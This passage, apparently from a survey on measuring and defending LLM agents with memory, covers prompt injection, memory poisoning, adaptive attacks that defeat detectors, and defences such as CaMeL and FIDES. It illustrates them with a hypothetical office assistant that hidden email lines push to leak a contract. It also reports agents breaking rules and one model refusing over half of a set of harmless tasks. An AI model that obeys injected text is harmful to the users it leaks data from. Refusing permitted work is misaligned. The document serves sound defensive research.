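Multiplying the rates for the two stages can also widen the difference between agents. Over the five attack classes that apply to both, Hermes stored hostile content twice as often as OpenClaw (68.33% against 34.25%), but its average two-stage rate is roughly eight times as high (about 44% against 5%). The ranking of attacks on Hermes changes too. False precedents reached memory more often than immediate commands (73.33% of cases against 42.67%), but immediate commands succeeded more often over both stages (37% against 26%).

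Multiplying the rates works only if each one covers just the cases that passed the previous stage. MPBench's retrieval rate meets this condition because it excludes failed writes. MemoryDojo's retrieval rate covers all later sessions, including those in runs where nothing hostile reached the store, so it already reflects failed writes. For Mem0 with the plain text, hostile content was in the context in 56.70% of later sessions, and the agent acted on it in 13.93% of those. The product is 7.90%, which matches the measured reach per later task. Multiplying by the insertion rate of 60.75% as well would count the failed writes twice and give 4.80%.

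### Per trajectory or per task

Reach per trajectory counts affected runs, while reach per later task counts affected sessions, so the two measures can rank systems differently. In MemoryDojo's single-setting trajectories with the plain hostile text, Graphiti ranks above Letta on one measure and below it on the other.

| System | Reach per trajectory | Reach per later task | Incidents per affected run |
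|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | 24.73% | 7.76% | About 2.4 |
| Letta | 16.67% | 15.30% | About 7 |

The last column follows from the other two, because these trajectories had 7.6 later sessions on average. The attack affected fewer runs with Letta, but it recurred in nearly every later session of those runs. On these figures, a firm worried about one large forged payment would prefer Letta, and a firm worried about a steady leak of invoices would prefer Graphiti. Reach per trajectory tends to rise with the number of later sessions, since each gives the attack another chance. It is therefore comparable only between trajectories of similar length.

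### Current drift or accumulated drift

Menon and colleagues measured current drift, while the earlier goal-drift study accumulated it over the run, and this choice can change which agent looks better. Suppose two agents each trade for 30 quarters. Agent A holds only the wrong stocks for the first 10 quarters and only the right ones for the last 20. Agent B holds only the right stocks for the first 25 quarters and only the wrong ones for the last 5. At the end of the run, A's current drift is 0 and B's is 1, so A looks better. Averaged over the run, A's drift is $10/30 \approx 0.33$ and B's is $5/30 \approx 0.17$, so B looks better.

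Current drift is more useful for predicting what the agent will do next, while accumulated drift better reflects the harm already done. If the assistant sent the supplier remarks about price at noon and then followed the rule all afternoon, its current drift is zero, but the supplier still has the remarks. A plot of drift at every step would show both.

### What a clean result can establish

In ConstraintRot, GLM-5.1 committed no violations in 27 episodes after compaction. Its true violation rate could still be well above zero. Let $U$ be the rate at which a clean result in $N$ independent runs would happen only 5% of the time. Then

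$$(1-U)^N = 0.05, \qquad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

If a model has no violations in 27 runs, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 10.5%. With the rule visible, the seven models together had no violations in 189 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 1.6%. If the office assistant received one request each working day that would break its rule, a 1.6% rate would mean about four violations a year.

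By the same calculation, Gemini 3.5 Flash's one violation in 27 episodes gives an upper limit of 16.4% on its violation rate, so the test is not good evidence that GLM-5.1 is safer. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 put the system prompt's goal above the user's in all 10 runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. To get the limit below 0.1%, a tester would need 2,995 runs without a failure, a figure that *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives for checking documents.

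The 10.5% limit means that if the true rate were higher, 27 clean runs would have been unlikely. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 10.5%. The tester also has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because stopping when the results look good makes the limit too low. If the list of outcomes has five entries, each with its own 95% limit, the chance that at least one limit is wrong can exceed 5%. A simple remedy is to allow each limit a 1% chance of error instead of 5%, which raises the limit for 27 clean runs to 15.7%.

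The formula also assumes independent runs. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same limit for text detectors, notes that samples with a shared origin can violate this assumption. Chen's 27 episodes are nine tasks run three times each. An agent that handles a task correctly once will probably do so again, so the second and third runs add less information than a new task would. A standard approximation for the effective number of runs is

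$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 27 episodes count as 13.5 and the limit rises to about 20%. If repeats always had the same result, only nine would count, and the limit would be 28%. A clean result gives no way to estimate $\rho$, because every run had the same outcome. Adding tasks is therefore usually a better use of compute than adding repeats, if the aim is to learn about rules that the test didn't include.

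### Repeated runs of the same task

Repeated runs are also needed to find out whether an agent can do a given task every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 tasks. Depending on the agent, the best and worst of ten identical runs of the whole benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature zero, which in theory removes randomness from the model's choice of tokens. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. A two-point improvement reported from a single run may therefore be noise.

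Two measures describe the range of outcomes. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If a task succeeded in $c$ of $m$ runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

A task that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs has a pass^5 of $56/252$, or 22%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

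One agent in the study solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, those figures would be 88% and 0.5%, so the agent must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Pass^k, the share of tasks solved in all k attempts, is the relevant measure for a rule that must hold every day, although five successful runs are still little evidence about the hundredth.

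Sediqin and colleagues found that the grade (pass, partial or fail) changed across five runs for 18 to 46% of tasks, depending on the model. They excluded runs that ended because of an infrastructure fault, such as exhausted credit, since these would have made the agents look less stable than they were. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability over two years of model releases, despite large gains in accuracy. Their consistency score for a task with success rate $p$ is $(2p-1)^2$. A task scores 1 whether the agent always fails or always succeeds, so the score means little without the success rate. They also keep safety violations out of their overall average, because a good average could hide an agent that does something disastrous in 1% of runs.

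Compaction probably adds to this variation, because the summary may differ from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues used harnesses that never compact, so their figures don't include this effect. A tester can separate the two sources of variation by making several summaries of one history and continuing the run several times from each.

To compare two settings, such as a short and a long history, the tester should run the same tasks in both and look only at the tasks whose results changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this by counting tasks that went from always solved to not always solved, and the reverse. If 12 tasks became unreliable with the long history and 3 became reliable, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 3.5% of the time.

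### Controls

A violation rate of 30% could mean that compaction erased a rule, that the agent never understood it, or that the task was confusing. Control conditions distinguish between these explanations.

The tester has to measure how often agents do what the attacker wants without an attack, and subtract that rate from the result. This control needs as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to an old Llama model 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and got at least one answer judged harmful for 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on that model, but the study's own baseline had used only one attempt per request. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact.

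In ConstraintRot, agents took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes when they had no rule against it. If agents given the rule took the action at the same rate after compaction, the rule would have lost all its effect, but a tester who assumed a baseline of zero would see only a partial loss.

A control run should keep the rule visible in the agent's context. If the agent still breaks the rule, compaction isn't the cause. The history should also be as long as it was before compaction, because length alone can weaken rule-following. Chen gave GLM-5.1 an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens containing the rule and found no violations. This excludes length as the cause at 5,900 tokens, but not at the 100,000 or more that real sessions reach.

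As in the grounding tests, putting the correct email or note directly into the context separates the model's errors from errors in storage and search.

Tests of a detector need harmless texts as well as attacks, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. In MPBench, CommandSans caught 52.33% of attacks and PIGuard only 38.33%, but CommandSans also flagged 45% of the harmless texts, compared with 0.33% for PIGuard. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. PromptArmor caught 67.67% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless texts. If one email in a thousand is hostile, it would raise about ten false alarms per thousand emails and catch an average of 0.68 attacks, so only about 6% of its warnings would be real. Tests of agents likewise need allowed requests that resemble the forbidden ones.

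### A measure for each failure

| Failure | Most informative measure | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | Share of attacker goals carried out, with the number of attempts and task utility | Taking the rate for one attempt as the risk from an attacker who can try again |
| Memory poisoning | Rate from hostile text to later action, per trajectory and per later task | Counting a write or a retrieval as harm |
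| Rule lost in compaction | Violations after compaction, compared with no rule and with the rule visible | Taking a finished task as proof that the agent followed the rule |
| Contextual drift | Drift at every step, measured against the goal in force at that step | Taking a correct restatement of the goal as proof that the agent pursues it |
| Overload | Change in success when only the length or only the number of steps changes | Blaming length when the longer task was also harder |
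| Grounding failure | Share of claims the evidence supports, with correct abstention | Taking a true answer as a grounded one |

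## Which defences hold when tested

Suppose the office assistant's vendor wants to stop the hidden lines in the supplier's email from making the assistant send the contract outside the firm. The vendor can use four kinds of defence, each relying on something different.

| Defence | In the office assistant | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns to rank the employee's request above anything in a mail | The model recognising who wrote the text |
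| Marking or filtering | The harness marks the mail as outside text, or a classifier blocks it | The model respecting the mark, or the classifier recognising the attack |
| Memory checks | The harness checks each note before saving or using it | A record of the note's origin, or other notes to compare it with |
| Limits on authority | The mail can supply a date but can't choose a recipient | Correct labels, and rules that code enforces |

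The ranking in the first row is called the instruction hierarchy. Developers train models to follow it using examples where, for instance, a tool result contradicts the user and the correct response is to follow the user. Marking does not change the model. Spotlighting, for example, puts special marks around outside text or encodes it, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that training, marking and filtering generally depend on learned behaviour and give no hard guarantee.

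### Why a static test flatters a defence

A static test uses a fixed list of attack texts, often written before the defence existed. Developers can tune a defence until it blocks everything on the list, but an attacker who learns how the defence works will write a different attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, some designed to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection. Their automated attacks adapted to each defence by proposing candidate texts, scoring the defended system's responses and revising the most successful candidates. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

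| Defence | What it does | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by origin | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 2% | 96% |

Detectors did little better. Attacks got past three of the four more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many successful attacks looked like a company policy or a routine step, so a detector could hardly flag them without also flagging harmless mail. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the same tool call appears in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time when they didn't know about the second run, and 95% when they knew and wrote text that had a different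 effect in each run.

These rates apply to a determined attacker with a lot of computing power. In the detector tests, the attack program also received the detector's confidence score, which a criminal writing to an office would not normally get. However, the criminal could test attacks on a copy of a public detector and send only the text that worked. Tests that rely on automated attacks can understate the danger. On a selected set of scenarios, automated attacks succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they block unsophisticated attacks with little overhead.

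Responses in 2026 to the study by Nasr and colleagues have differed. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish attack success rates over many attempts, and the rates for their newest models are far below 90%. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, instead cite the study as a reason not to rely on probabilistic defences where security is critical. They work on limits on authority, the fourth kind of defence, which Nasr and colleagues did not test. Five of the researchers on the Nasr study had helped design CaMeL, the best-known defence of this kind.

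### CaMeL: a plan written before the mail arrives

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses two models and an interpreter, the program that carries out the plan. It would handle the request about delivery dates as follows.

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no mail. It writes a short program to search for the supplier's mails, extract the dates, look up the project team and send the team a summary.
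2. The interpreter runs the search and stores the mails in variables. The planning model never receives their contents.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the mails and returns the dates. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits labels from everything used to write it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter passes the tool call, its arguments and their labels to a policy, a piece of code that allows or refuses the call.

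The hidden lines about forwarding the contract reach only the quarantined model. They may mislead it, but the program has no step that forwards a contract, and no email can add one. They could still make the quarantined model return a false date.

Fixing the plan does not protect the values in it. If the program took the team's addresses from an email, an attacker could insert another address without changing any step of the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL by checking the plan in advance with temporal logic, cites this kind of attack as the reason for the labels. With them, a policy can refuse any recipient whose address came from the supplier. In the running example, the addresses come from an old note, so the protection depends on the note still having a correct label.

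### FIDES: labels on the context itself

FIDES, from Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the planning model choose one step at a time. Information flow control is an older security technique that attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. Each item in FIDES has an integrity label, trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$), and a list of permitted readers. If $z$ derives from $x$ and $y$, its label is

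$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ means that $z$ is untrusted if either source is, and that only people who may read both sources may read $z$. If Ana, Ruth and the employee may read the contract, and Ruth, Tomas and the employee may read a memo on prices, then only Ruth and the employee may read a summary of both.

The assistant's context starts out trusted. When the mail search returns untrusted text, FIDES keeps the context trusted by replacing that text with a variable name. The planner can then have a quarantined model summarise the text, and can pass the summary to the mail tool without reading it. The planner can also read the text itself, but this makes the whole context untrusted and restricts what the assistant may do afterwards. A compromise is to ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the supplier has proposed a new date. The answer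 still depends on untrusted text, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction.

Code checks each tool call before running it. One rule permits an action with real consequences only if the decision and its sensitive arguments come from trusted sources. Another permits sending data only to people allowed to read it. In this system, the assistant could send the team an untrusted summary because the employee's request determined both the action and the recipients.

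### What the limits cost

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none against FIDES. With FIDES's checks switched off, 21 succeeded because the planner could open a variable and continue. The benchmark's code counted three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspection. They discount, for example, attacks that change the text of an answer but no action, so a false delivery date in a summary would not count as a success.

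The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With FIDES, average completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 50%. Some of these failures are intended, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Others come from the model's trouble with variables, and a stronger model helps. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

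*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 paper, is more favourable to CaMeL, reporting that it stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo and keeps task performance comparable. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in task performance from such systems at up to 30%. More recently, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a test in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

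Their study also found that an attack can succeed when one agent passes text to another, even if every agent obeys CaMeL's rules. Suppose the office assistant passes the finished summary to a second agent that sends mail. The second agent receives the summary as part of its instructions, so its planning model treats the supplier's hidden lines as a trusted request. On a version of AgentDojo split among several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent. It fell to zero when the agents passed instructions and outside data through separate channels. These tests used no policies on the values, so they measured only whether an attack could change the plan.

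Another newer system, PRUDENTIA, tells the planner about the rules so that it can avoid breaking them. Kolluri and colleagues built it on FIDES and argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because tests let the undefended agent act without asking, while real products often ask a person to approve risky actions. With o3-mini, a basic agent that must get approval for every consequential action completes 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA.

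PRUDENTIA can also ask the employee to endorse a whole mail once, instead of separately approving ten actions that the mail requests. This is risky because endorsement makes everything in the mail trusted, including text the employee overlooked. The experiments assume that a person would catch any attack, and the paper leaves the design of the approval screen to future work.

### Defences for memory

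An action check can't protect the assistant from a false note that is labelled as trusted or has no label. Defences for long-term memory try to keep such notes out, ignore them or remove them.

| Defence | Attack it stops | Attack it misses | Legitimate memory it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus check | One false note among several honest ones | Several false notes that agree | Correct notes that contradict older ones |
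| Shadow memory | An attack spread over many steps of a session | A false note from an earlier session | None, though it may block legitimate actions |
| Provenance gate | An outsider's claim that would pass for the employee's | A false claim from a trusted source | Useful outside facts, if the gate rejects them outright |
| Deletion after discovery | Reuse of a known false note | Copies and procedures derived from the note | Little, or everything since the last backup |

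The last column describes what each design can discard. The studies mostly report how many tasks the agent completes, and that number can stay high even when the agent loses notes that no test task needed.

**Consensus checks.** *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the agent reason separately from each memory it retrieves. If one line of reasoning differs enough from the others, the system ignores the memory behind it and stores the faulty reasoning as a lesson for later. If the assistant retrieved five notes about the project team and only one included the outside mailbox, the system would probably ignore that note.

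The paper reports that A-MemGuard cut attack success by more than 97% on an agent for medical records when the attacker wrote directly to memory, and by more than 60% for indirect attacks, which are closer to the supplier's mail. It was also the most accurate of the defences compared on harmless tasks. However, the paper assumes that most of the memory is untainted. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the memory with forged records that agree with one another. The office assistant's own records of mail to the outside mailbox could also outnumber the untainted records.

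The check also needs records it can compare, so an adapted version in *MemForm* (2026) skips validation when there is only one. Torres and colleagues think the method doesn't apply to stores of plain facts, because these contain no lines of reasoning to compare. And if Ruth really has left the team, the first note to record it will be correct but will disagree with all the older ones.

**Shadow memory.** Despite its name, this defence does not guard the agent's long-term memory. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, give a monitor its own short record of security-relevant events. With $m_t$ for this record, $s_{t-1}$ for the latest step and $a_t$ for the action the agent proposes,

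$$m_t = M(m_{t-1}, s_{t-1}), \qquad d_t = J(a_t \mid m_t)$$

A memory manager $M$ updates the record, and a judge $J$ returns the decision $d_t$ to approve or block the action. If an email at step 3 asks for the contract and the assistant prepares to send the contract at step 40, the record can still contain the request. Rereading the whole history at every step would also catch the request, but the total amount of text processed would grow with the square of the number of steps.

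The monitor, ShadowMem, uses a small model, Qwen3-4B. It cut the success rate of attacks that chain harmless-looking tool calls from 100% to 8.3%, with 94.4% utility on benign tasks. No repeated indirect injections succeeded, and benign utility in that test was 73.0%, about the same as without a defence. But the attacker had no access to the defence, so the tests don't meet the standard that Nasr and colleagues propose. The paper also excludes memory poisoning and goal drift. If the false note about the mailbox was written last month, today's session may contain nothing suspicious for the monitor to record.

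**Provenance-gated writes and retrieval.** A provenance gate checks the label on a piece of content before letting the agent store it or later retrieve it for a given purpose. The supplier's mail could support a note about delivery dates but not one about who receives internal mail. *MemLineage* (2026) adds cryptographic signatures to the labels and links each note to the entries the agent derived it from. According to the paper, a summary of hostile text looks identical to a legitimate summary without such links.

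The harness has to create the provenance label itself. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which one planted line of false provenance defeated a simple check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each result to the tool call that produced it fixed this problem. A correct label still doesn't make a claim true. If a criminal takes over a trusted user's account, a false note sent from it will carry a trusted label.

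A gate that rejected everything from outsiders would also reject the delivery dates. Storing them with a restricted label avoids this. Torres and colleagues take a less formal approach in AM-Sentry, which has a policy for saving memories, with three levels of strictness, and an optional screen that removes suspicious entries on retrieval. They report much lower attack success with little loss of utility. However, both parts depend on detecting suspicious entries, so a plausible one may pass.

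Deleting a false note after it is discovered leaves behind any entries derived from it. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that learn new procedures from old ones, in which removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every procedure derived from them recovered more, but not all, and that test relied on a perfect list of the derived procedures.

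Records of origin make such a list possible. Shah and Kathrotia tested 120 deliberately faulty runs, and full records identified the exact step at fault in 98.3% of them. Without the links between pieces of content, this fell to 48.3%. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults themselves, so the rate may be lower for faults they did not foresee.

Restoring the whole memory from a backup needs no links, but it also discards legitimate notes. If the assistant saves ten notes each working day and the last clean backup is 15 working days old, the employee loses up to 150 notes. Screening memories only on retrieval avoids this loss. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which proposes a way to repair poisoned memory, uses such a screen as a baseline, in which a model cleans the retrieved memories before the agent receives them. The false note can stay in the store, so the screen has to catch it every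 time it is retrieved.

### Summaries of mixed sources

Labels work well until a model rewrites several sources as one text. By mid-afternoon, the assistant's history contains the employee's instructions and sixty mails, and compaction turns them into a single summary. Under the rule that FIDES uses, one untrusted source is enough to make the result untrusted:

$$\mathbf{T} \sqcup \mathbf{T} \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \mathbf{U} = \mathbf{U}$$

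The employee's instructions are now part of a text labelled untrusted, so the assistant can't use them to justify sending mail. If the harness drops the label to keep the assistant working, the supplier's claims have the same authority as the employee's instructions. Zhan and colleagues found this authority collapse when agents consolidate memories.

Shah and Kathrotia list several ways to avoid the choice. The harness can summarise trusted and untrusted turns separately, label each claim, keep outside text in variables, or replace old tool results with placeholders. Separate summaries are probably the simplest for the office assistant, but some sentences draw on both trusted and untrusted turns. For example, "Ruth approved the date that the supplier proposed" combines a colleague's decision with an outsider's claim. Labelling the parts requires a model to identify which words came from which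 source, and an attacker can target that model too. Placeholders avoid rewriting, but the assistant has to reopen the emails when it needs them.

### False facts without a command

A filter that looks for commands will miss a poisoned memory written as a statement of fact, such as a note that an outside archive receives copies of all mail. The best detector on MPBench caught fewer than half of such attacks. Wei and colleagues cite another benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned memories, many of which looked harmless on their own.

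An alternative is to require better evidence before the agent relies on a claim. The system in *Before It Persists* may store any observation as evidence, but promotes it to a belief only if it has enough independent support and nothing conflicts with it. This would help with the archive, since a real company policy should appear in more than one place. It would help less with the delivery date, which only the supplier knows. An attacker with several accounts could also fake the independent support. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das therefore check the metadata of entries for signs of coordination, though a single well-placed email might not show any.

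Limits on authority don't require the assistant to recognise the falsehood. If only the employee can add a recipient, the false archive policy can't redirect mail, however plausible it sounds. But this limit doesn't stop the assistant from reporting a forged delivery date, because reporting delivery dates is part of its job.

### Whether training can be enough

Kolluri and colleagues argue that only limits enforced by code can give guarantees. A trained defence still relies on the model that reads the hostile text to decide whether to follow it. A low attack success rate covers only the attacks tried so far, and Nasr and colleagues showed how quickly it can change. In their experiments, attackers often defeated trained defences by imitating a system message.

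One argument for training is that newer models resist attacks better. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and in none of 949 cases against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still succeed. But older trained defences learned from fixed or weak attacks, so their failure doesn't show that all training must fail. Nasr and colleagues themselves note that image classifiers gained real robustness when developers generated new attacks throughout training, although only against the kinds of attack used.

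Training can also protect what a rule about actions does not cover, such as the accuracy of a summary, and it lets the agent follow a colleague's to-do list. But it may also make the agent refuse harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the multi-agent test, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

The guarantee from code holds only if the labels are correct, the policies are suitable, and the user, planner and tools are trustworthy. It also doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, so the planner could misread the request and write to the wrong colleague without any attack. When strict rules lead to constant requests for approval, people start approving them without reading.

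Within those assumptions, though, the guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and no training result so far supports the same claim for a trained model. This is a strong reason to put the limit in code for actions that the employee can't undo, such as sending the contract outside the firm, even when the measured rate of successful attacks on the model is close to zero. Better training still helps behind that limit, because the model completes more tasks within the rules and is harder to fool about the dates.

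## Applying red-teaming practice to agents with memory

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. Testers have good methods for agents that finish their work in one session. Those methods need changes for the office assistant, because a false note it saves today may have no effect until the employee sends an invoice three weeks later.

### Official lists and guidance

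OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, drew on more than 100 contributors for its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Entry ASI06 covers memory and context poisoning. ASI01 covers goal hijacking, and OWASP's example is hidden prompts that made assistants leak data. The supplier's hidden request for the contract would probably fall under ASI01, and the false claim about the team's mailbox under ASI06.

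Velida's *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents* quotes ASI06's nine guidelines for developers and checks a health-data agent against each one. The guidelines include scanning new memory writes before saving them, keeping different users' memories apart, limiting how long data stays, recording where each entry came from, and stopping an agent's own output from flowing back into trusted memory automatically. The last of these applies to the office assistant's record of last month's mail, which lent support to the false address. Velida's agent saved messages without scanning them and shared one cache of tool results among all sessions. Developers can find missing safeguards like these quickly with a checklist, but it doesn't measure how well a safeguard works.

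OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by one of the leads of ASI06, describes a flaw that Cisco found in Claude Code. After a developer approved installing a software package, hostile content could reach the agent's memory, system prompt and hooks. A hook could enforce the rule about outside mail, so testers have to inspect hooks and settings as well as notes.

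MITRE, a US research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a numbered catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) has two variants. In the memory variant, the attacker gets instructions or preferences into the agent's memory. In the thread variant, defined in the entry *Thread*, the instructions stay in a conversation that may continue over several sessions. An assistant with no long-term memory could therefore still be vulnerable if an employee keeps one conversation open all week. Two teams can use the entry numbers to check whether they have tested the same attack, although an entry does not specify how to test for it.

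The US standards agency NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks in November 2026. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sorts them by the stage of a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the new edition focuses on agents, and comments are open until 18 December. Other official guidance on agents is also at an early stage. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was still asking the public how to measure and improve agents' security (CAISI, 2026).

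For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute attacked an agent in AgentDojo that ran on a Claude model from October 2024. They developed attacks on some of the office tasks and measured them on the others, so that they could not tune an attack to the tasks used to test it. The best existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases and the best new one in 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

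CAISI also tried five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because an average gives the harmless email and the ransom the same weight. The model is too old for the rates to matter now, but held-out tasks and separate severity ratings would improve most tests of memory.

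### The public competitions

The UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Gray Swan held a public competition in March and April 2025. Participants competed for \$171,800 in prizes by trying to elicit 44 harmful behaviours from 22 models, and 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest challenge of its kind to date.

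Its successor concentrated on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if code confirmed the harmful action and a judge model found that the agent's reply did not reveal it. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, so the participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

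The rates depend heavily on whether they are calculated over all attempts or only submissions. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and submit only promising attempts for judging. The overall rate is 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. A vendor comparing its own test with the competition has to use the same denominator.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A small team could therefore save time by starting with attacks that have worked on the most robust model available.

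### What carries over and what does not

A threat model for an agent with memory still has to specify what the attacker can write, see and know. It should also specify how many messages the attacker can send over several weeks and whether the attacker ever learns the result. The attacker's goal has to include both what should happen and when, such as redirecting an invoice in a later session. Severity has to account for how long the effect lasts and whether deleting the original note would end it.

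Searching for attacks still takes both people and programs. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the second competition's results, so the choice of testers matters. A program can try thousands of variations, but it has to select them by their effect in later sessions, since MemoryDojo's improved texts often did worse in the session where the agent first read them.

Starting every attempt from a fixed state does not carry over to agents with memory. Each scenario in the second competition consisted of a prepared conversation, one piece of hostile text and one turn by the agent. Such a test misses a false note in memory that affects the agent only in later turns, and the reset deletes the note before it can have that effect.

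Persistent memory also changes what repeated attempts measure. If testers reset the memory after each attempt, 25 attempts give 25 chances against the same agent, and the results show how much its response varies. Without a reset, the agent's store may already contain text from the first attempt when the second begins, which is closer to a criminal who keeps writing to the same employee. Testers need to run both versions and report the results separately.

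### AgentLAB's long attacks

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that unfold over several turns, using 644 cases in 28 simulated environments. One model plans each attack, a second writes the hostile text and revises it in response to the agent's actions, and a third judges whether the attack succeeded. The benchmark measures attack success rates on six models.

| Attack | What the attacker does | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
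|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | Poses as a user and persuades the agent over several messages | 59.8% | 46.2% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining | Poses as a user and splits a harmful task into harmless-looking tool calls | 94.6% | 95.9% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | Plants text that favours a different goal | 73.7% | 15.8% | 5.3% |
| Task injection | Links a harmful task to the user's through plausible steps | 21.5% | 43.1% | 0.0% |
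| Memory poisoning | Plants false preferences that later seem to justify a harmful action | 51.3% | 67.3% | 38.8% |

The paper's overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1 excludes task injection. The average across all five attacks is 60.2%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection but failed in 38.8% of the memory cases, so a vendor that tested only for injection would have missed a serious weakness. Testing only for injection would also overstate how well one defence works. A classifier that looks for hostile instructions in tool results lowered the average success of task injection over the six models from 54% to 12%, but lowered that of memory poisoning only from 51% to 38%, probably because a false preference contains no obvious instruction. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences built for one-shot attacks generally fail against long ones, which is too sweeping given how well the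 classifier did against task injection.

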